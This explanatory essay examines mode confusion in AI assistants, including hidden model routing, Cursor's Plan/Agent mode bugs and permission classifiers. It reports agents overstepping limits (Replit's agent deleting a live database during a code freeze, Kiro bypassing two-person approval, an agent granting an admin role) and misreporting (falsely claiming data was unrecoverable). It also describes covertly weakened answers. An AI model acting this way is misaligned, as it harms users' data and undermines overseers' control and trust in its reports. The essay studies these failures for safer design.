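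The argument has some force against a user who is trying to evade the safeguard. But a legitimate researcher flagged by mistake would have received a poor answer and had no reason to distrust it. Such users could not have reported the false alarms either, so outsiders could not check that there were few. Critics objected that a tool should either do what its user asks or say that it won't (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Within about a day of the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. It warned that users might see more false alarms because of its work on the filters.

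According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, a flagged request in the web, desktop and mobile applications goes to a model from the company's Opus series, and the user is told which one. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describe the same approach for the newer models. A notice explains the switch, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The menu also changes to the weaker model and stays there for the rest of the conversation. This is better feedback than a notice alone, because a user who overlooks the notice can still read the current mode from the menu. But the user has to switch back by hand, and the filter may trigger another switch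 if the original request is still in the conversation.

Users still cannot always foresee the switch. The filters check everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so text that the user never typed or saw can trigger it. Users can turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit it or send it to a weaker model. This is like an autopilot that needed the pilot's approval before changing mode, and it is practical in a chat because the conversation can wait while the user decides.

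These descriptions come from the companies themselves. Nobody seems to have tested independently whether the notices always appear, or how many users notice them.

### Planning and acting in coding agents

An unexpected change of model gives the user a worse or different answer, while an unexpected change of permission mode in a coding agent can let the agent alter the user's files. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has an Ask mode for questions, a Plan mode for preparing work without carrying it out, and an Agent mode for making the changes.

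Cursor's staff have acknowledged a fault that can make the mode shown on screen differ from the one in the system prompt, the instructions the software sends to the model along with the user's messages. It affected both the editor and the command-line program. A user could select Agent mode, and the agent would behave as if it were still in Ask mode. Until a fix was ready, staff suggested starting a new chat in Agent mode and not switching modes within it. Users could also state the mode in their own message, in effect correcting the automation's record of the mode by hand.

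A mode mismatch is mostly a nuisance when it stops the agent from making changes the user wants, but it is more dangerous when it lets the agent make changes the user has not approved. In a user report titled *I can't believe this bug is back again*, about an April 2026 version of Cursor, the agent was in Plan mode and asked what the work should cover. It treated the user's answer as approval to start and requested a switch to Agent mode. The software returned a message to the agent that the user had rejected the switch, but the next message said the agent was now in Agent mode.

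According to the report's title, the agent damaged files, but according to its text, the user intervened before any files changed. Another user in the same discussion reported that for weeks the agent had started implementing in Plan mode with no visible switch, and that they had to add "don't implement yet" to some prompts. These are users' accounts, and nobody has published a trace of either session. However, a Cursor staff member called the problem a known class of bug and described it as a race, in which the outcome depended on whether the software processed the rejection or the mode update first.

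The agent's instructions may also have contributed. According to the first user, they prohibited edits in Plan mode until the agent was explicitly instructed to make them, and required the user's consent for mode switches, but also directed the agent to switch proactively to the best mode. If the user quoted them accurately, the requirements conflicted before the software mishandled the rejection. Staff advised users to turn off automatic mode switching and to add "stay in plan mode" when answering the agent's questions.

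### An example with two variables

A mismatch like this is simple enough to search for by computer. The following example is this reference's own illustration. It does not reproduce Cursor's code, and its faulty rules are guesses that fit the reports. It has two variables:

- shown, the mode on the user's screen, which is Plan or Agent
- told, the mode in the instructions sent to the model, which is also Plan or Agent.

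Both start as Plan. Four events can change them, and the agent can request a switch only while told is Plan:

| Event | Correct rule | Faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| User selects Plan | Both become Plan | Same as the correct rule |
| User selects Agent | Both become Agent | Only shown becomes Agent |
| Agent requests Agent mode and user approves | Both become Agent | Same as the correct rule |
| Agent requests Agent mode and user rejects | Neither changes | Only told becomes Agent |

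The invariant is

shown = told.

It expresses the simplest belief a user could have, that the agent is in the mode on the screen. A model checker of the kind Rushby used on the altitude capture would find that a single event can break it:

| Event | Shown | Told | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Plan | Plan | Holds |
| Agent requests Agent mode and user rejects | Plan | Agent | Broken |

The user has just refused permission and sees Plan on the screen, so the next message is likely to be another remark about the plan, and the agent may respond by editing files. The other faulty rule breaks the invariant in the opposite direction, with shown set to Agent and told set to Plan, which is the nuisance that Cursor's staff acknowledged. The search reaches all four combinations of shown and told with both faulty rules, but only the two matching combinations with the correct rules.

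Software rarely updates two records at exactly the same time. If the screen changes a moment before the instructions do, the invariant fails briefly even in a sound design. The analyst can allow for this by requiring a match only when the agent is about to change something, much as Rushby compared the pilot's belief with the autopilot only after the pilot acted. Checking only when the user sends a message would not be enough, because an agent can work through many steps after one message, and the user may switch it back to Plan partway through.

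Designers can also prevent a mismatch by storing the mode once and using that record for both the screen and the instructions. A separate program that blocks edits whenever the stored mode is Plan would add protection, because it would not depend on the model following its instructions.

### What a check of this kind can cover

The same technique applies to model routing. The analyst does not have to describe how a router or filter makes its decisions, which would be impractical for a program trained on data. It is enough to treat the switch as an event that can happen at any moment and then check what the rest of the software does about it. These requirements could all be checked in this way:

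| Requirement | Case that would fail |
|---|---|
| If another model answers, a notice names it | ChatGPT's safety routing in September 2025 |
| The mode on the screen matches the mode in the instructions | The fault acknowledged by Cursor |
| A rejected switch changes nothing | The user report about Cursor's Plan mode |
| Any safeguard that weakens an answer produces a notice | Claude Fable 5's restriction on AI development at launch |

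Requiring only that the name on the screen match the model that answered is not enough. Fable 5 would have met that requirement despite its hidden restriction, because the restriction did not replace the model.

Searching the mode logic cannot show whether a filter flags the right requests, whether an agent will treat an answer to its question as permission to begin, or whether a model told to plan will refrain from editing. All three depend on trained behaviour, which developers have to test on many examples and cannot check exhaustively. This is a strong reason to enforce permission modes in ordinary software. A rule that blocks edits in Plan mode takes only a few lines of logic, and a model checker can examine it completely.

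## What users wrongly believe an AI assistant will do

Many users type an instruction such as "do not change any code" and then treat the assistant as if it had entered an enforced permission mode in which it cannot change code. But the instruction is only more text for the model to take into account when it chooses its next action. If the assistant could edit files before the user typed the instruction, it still can.

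ChatGPT and Cursor had modes and sometimes showed them badly. Here the user assumes a mode that the software does not have. The user model has two states, open and frozen, and the agent makes no edits in the frozen one. The software has a single state, in which the agent can always edit. In Bredereke and Lankenau's refinement test, where S is the user model and P is the machine as the user perceives it, one sequence causes the trouble:

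⟨user declares a freeze, agent edits a file⟩ is in traces(P) but not in traces(S).

A better display could not fix this, because there is no frozen state to display. Either the designers have to add one or the user has to stop believing there is one.

### The code freeze at SaaStr

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the agent received eleven warnings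 in capital letters.

The agent kept changing code. On the ninth day, Lemkin found that it had deleted the live database, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The database held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. SaaStr says the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty.

The agent could reach the live data because Replit used one database for previews, testing and the finished application, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains. SaaStr had never imagined this and wonders in its account whether that was its own fault. The agent then wrongly said that nobody could restore the data, which SaaStr eventually recovered. Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that reversed database changes, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*.

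SaaStr therefore held three wrong beliefs, and Replit responded to each of them:

| What SaaStr believed | How the service worked in July 2025 | What Replit changed |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to freeze the code would stop changes | The agent could still change anything it had access to | It added a planning mode |
| Test data and live data were separate | One database held both | It separated them and barred the agent from modifying the live one |
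| Nobody could recover the deleted data | A rollback could restore it | It gave the agent access to Replit's documentation |

The first two beliefs came from ordinary practice in software companies, but the agent supplied the third. Its replies could also have reinforced the first. Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a reply that repeats his phrase almost word for word and adds that the freeze was "active". The reply reads as if the agent had broken out of a freeze mode, but the conversation was the system's only record of a freeze.

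Most of the detail comes from Lemkin and his company, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion on 20 July and promised to separate the databases, according to TechTarget.

### What Replit can now enforce

Separating the databases was the stronger remedy. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read it only through a read-only copy. This restriction applies regardless of what the user types or how the model responds.

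Users could still misjudge the boundary. If the agent removes a column from the test database, Replit removes it from the live one when the user next publishes the application, though it first flags changes that could remove data and asks for approval. The company also warns that an application may be using another database that the user connected. It describes the restriction only for the live database that Replit manages, so the same protection may not apply to databases that users connected themselves.

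Masad offered the planning mode in answer to complaints about ignored code freezes, and Replit (2025) launched it that September. In April 2026 Replit (2026) fixed a fault in which the software "silently ignored" users who switched the mode on partway through a conversation. Those users had selected a real mode but were wrong about which one they were in. In the forum thread *Plan vs Build in the new Replit UI*, one user could not tell whether the mode was on, because only the button's colour changed and the phone's night setting had altered the screen's colours. Another complained that the agent was making changes in planning mode.

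Replit's help page *Plan vs build mode* used to describe a Plan toggle under which the agent would change no files. The newer version tells users to ask for a plan in plain language, "without a separate mode", and to say explicitly if they do not want the agent to start building. Other Replit documentation still describes a Plan button, so it is unclear whether the mode remains. If plain-language requests have replaced it, users who want only a plan again have to rely on an instruction, though their live database is much safer than Lemkin's was.

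SaaStr doubted from the start that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. A planning mode ends as soon as the user approves a plan, but a freeze has to last through any other work until somebody lifts it.

### A separate check on each action

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case from that year in which an agent also exceeded a limit its user had stated, but another program stopped it. The user asked the coding agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. This limit applied to the access the agent was supposed to grant, whereas Lemkin's freeze applied to the agent itself, but both limits existed only in the users' requests.

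The agent was running in auto mode, a permission mode in which a classifier trained to recognise dangerous actions checks each action before it runs. The classifier blocked the action because the role did not match the request. Anthropic lists two more actions that the classifier stopped. One would have published an internal report on a public website, and the other would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

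A vendor chose to publish these successes, and they do not show how many dangerous actions got through. A classifier also gives a weaker guarantee than Replit's database rule, which blocks every modification of the live database. A classifier assesses each case and can be wrong, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Even a fixed rule fails if the agent can get around it. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. That access let it bypass a requirement that two people approve changes to live systems, and it took an AWS cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

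### What people expect an assistant to be able to do

One company's mistake cannot show how common such beliefs are. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for them in a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*. The assistant in these conversations could only exchange text, so it could not browse the web, run code, open files or remember earlier conversations.

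O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to screen 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python, then checked the 754 that it flagged. In 450 of them, about 4 per cent of the conversations screened, a user wrote as though the assistant had an ability it lacked, for example by giving it a web address and asking it to use the data there. The true share of mistaken users could be higher, because many misconceptions leave no trace in a log and the researchers counted only eight easily recognised kinds. It could also be lower, because some users may have been testing the assistant.

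The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of the 450 conversations. In others it answered with qualifications, or produced text as though it had done what the user asked. Among the most common misconceptions, refusals were rarest for the tasks that were easiest to imitate convincingly. A user who asks such an assistant to run a program and receives plausible output has no reason to stop believing that it can run programs.

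Many of today's assistants can do some of these things, so these particular mistakes are out of date. But it is still hard to know what a given product can do. O'Brien and colleagues note that whether users were right to expect ChatGPT to run Python code depended on the date and their subscription.

Users can be mistaken in further ways about agents that act for them. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026), 31 people each tried two tasks with either OpenAI's Operator or a similar agent, Manus. The tasks were planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent like these. They were generally successful and impressed, though the tasks were deliberately simple. Even so, the agents' abilities did not match what participants expected, and the agents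 acted as if participants trusted them without first giving them reason to. The study had no comparison group doing the tasks by hand, so it identifies difficulties without measuring their effects.

### What people notice afterwards

Users could correct wrong beliefs by checking the results, but they often miss faults that leave no visible sign. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described accepting plausible work without examining it and realising only later that they had done so. They then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, had a defect that passed the available checks in others, and visibly failed the checks in the rest.

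Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Either their checks were too general to reveal the fault, or they misread the evidence of it. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator who took minutes to notice a vanished glide path indication had a similar problem, since in both cases the sign of trouble was something missing.

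Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied failures in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find 4,367 that described such failures. They sorted the failures into 23 categories, including agents exceeding their authority and misreporting what they had done. The count is not a failure rate, because people choose what to post and the model missed about a third of the cases that human annotators found in a test sample.

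Mittal and colleagues then showed scenarios based on the categories to 73 experienced users. Participants judged the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than did people who only considered it plausible. These are opinions about scenarios, but they suggest that users recognise a failure best after it has happened to them.

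One possible alternative is to teach users how the system works. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Use to Oversight* with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a video on how to use one, and the others watched a video that also explained how it worked. All then wrote a cover letter with the assistant, which occasionally suggested text containing planted spelling or grammar errors.

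Rismani and colleagues expected the better-informed group to make fewer mistakes, and in a pilot with eight people that group had accepted proportionately fewer faulty suggestions. In the main study, the better-informed participants understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but they accepted more of the faulty suggestions and left more grammatical errors in their letters. The researchers suggest that understanding the assistant better made these participants too trusting.

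The reversal between the pilot and the main study is a reason for caution, and a grammatical error is much less serious than a deleted database. Still, a general explanation of how a system works does not enable a user to identify which suggestion to distrust.

### Approving one action at a time

Many agents ask permission before they run a command, which makes the user the safeguard. Anthropic tested how well this works with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not that it was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6 per cent). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

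Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that it allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Similarly, the officers of the Royal Majesty stopped watching a receiver that had seldom needed their attention.

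Anthropic sells the product and published these results to justify making auto mode the default for many subscribers. It doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands by mistake, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where approving a bad command would not destroy anything they cared about, and developers may be more careful with their own work. Low stakes don't easily explain the drop during long sessions, though, because the stakes were the same throughout.

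Anthropic found a similar pattern in ordinary use. Users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. People may examine a plan more closely because they can compare it with what they want. Plans may also need correcting more often than single commands.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Respondents understood an agent mainly through what they could see, such as its output, logs and changes to files, and were less sure what it did with their data or why it chose an action. They based permissions on the action's risk, whether it fitted the task, and how familiar they were with the agent. Time pressure reduced their scrutiny.

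Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. Permission to run shell commands, for example, covers far more than the one command the user had in mind. They also want users to be able to refuse a whole approach. A user who rejects one command may believe this rules out the approach behind it, but the agent is still allowed to try another command with the same effect.

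### Where the comparison with cockpits holds

Replit's ignored planning switch and its single database were both ordinary software. Engineers could have described how each behaved in a few lines, and users were surprised because the interface did not show this behavior. The argument about aircraft applies to both almost unchanged.

Auto mode has rules of the same kind. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. This is an indirect mode change with a published threshold, much like an autopilot's. Auto mode also suspends users' permission rules that allow very broad groups of commands, and restores them when the user switches to another mode. A user who wrote such a permission rule months ago may forget that it will apply again. Model checking could examine both of these behaviors completely.

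The comparison weakens when the surprising behaviour comes from the language model. Degani and Heymann's algorithm needs a full list of the machine's states, and nobody has one for a language model. The model's response depends on the whole conversation, including files and web pages the user may never have read, so two requests that look identical to a person can lead to different actions.

An AI assistant's behaviour also changes over time. Airliners have this problem on a smaller scale, as when one airline flew three versions of the same flight management software. Replit changed its planning mode much faster, launching it, repairing it and rewriting its instructions in about a year without having to retrain anyone. Wording also affects an assistant's behaviour, as lex-au found when a change of tone in a request to ChatGPT led to an answer from a different model.

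The argument that mode confusion and automation surprises are requirements failures assumes a trained operator. Wang and colleagues point out that research on supervising automation studied trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas AI agents take open-ended tasks from ordinary people. Because these users have no required training, there is no agreed standard for what a competent user should know.

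Designers can still use a version of the test for separating training failures from requirements failures. They could show typical users the screen just after someone declares a code freeze and ask whether the agent can delete the database. If most say no, the product encourages that belief. Designers could then teach a second group that instructions do not remove an agent's abilities. That group would probably answer correctly, but the same training would not have given Lemkin a freeze, because Replit offered no control that enforced one. He could only have stopped using the agent or kept the data somewhere it could not reach.

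One simple user model does work for language models, namely that the agent may do anything its permissions allow, at any moment, whatever anybody has told it. The agent's behavior can never contradict this model as long as the permissions are enforced. Like other loose user models, it does not help the user predict the next action. It does help the user decide which actions to make impossible before starting, which is what matters for a code freeze.

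### Whose job it is to know the limits

Some commentators blamed Lemkin for the deleted database. The Stack suggested that he had accepted the claim about recovery without reading the documentation, and flyingpenguin's blog post *Failure to RTFM Leads to Viral Integrity Vibe Breach by Replit* made the same argument. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had already complained of "rogue changes" and overwritten code before the ninth day, so he had good evidence that the agent could disregard his instructions.

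Lemkin asked on X how anyone could use such a tool for live work "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". SaaStr argues that critical systems need controls that an AI agent cannot bypass, with human approval for destructive actions. This is the more persuasive position for a product like Replit, which currently tells newcomers that they need no technical knowledge. Such users cannot be expected to ask whether test data and live data share a database.

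But requiring approval for everything would not meet the obligation. Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that skips permission checks, and Gusto, one of its customers, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing engineers towards skipping the checks. Boundaries that users write may not work well either. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants had written in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

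This favours a few default boundaries, set by designers, around actions nobody can undo, with an easy way to reverse the rest. Wang and colleagues reached a related conclusion after sorting 695 documented incidents with AI agents into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when users took part in each step and when the agent worked largely alone. What users could see, stop and undo depended on how the product was set up as well as on the model. Incident databases favour cases that attracted publicity, so we cannot use these incidents to estimate how often agents fail, but they show that keeping a person involved is not enough to prevent failures.

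Users still have to learn some limits, because many errors break no rule that software could enforce. A permission system can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it cannot detect a silent defect in the agent's code. Designers can help by providing better tests and more candid reports of what the agent did, but users have to know that a result that looks finished may be wrong.
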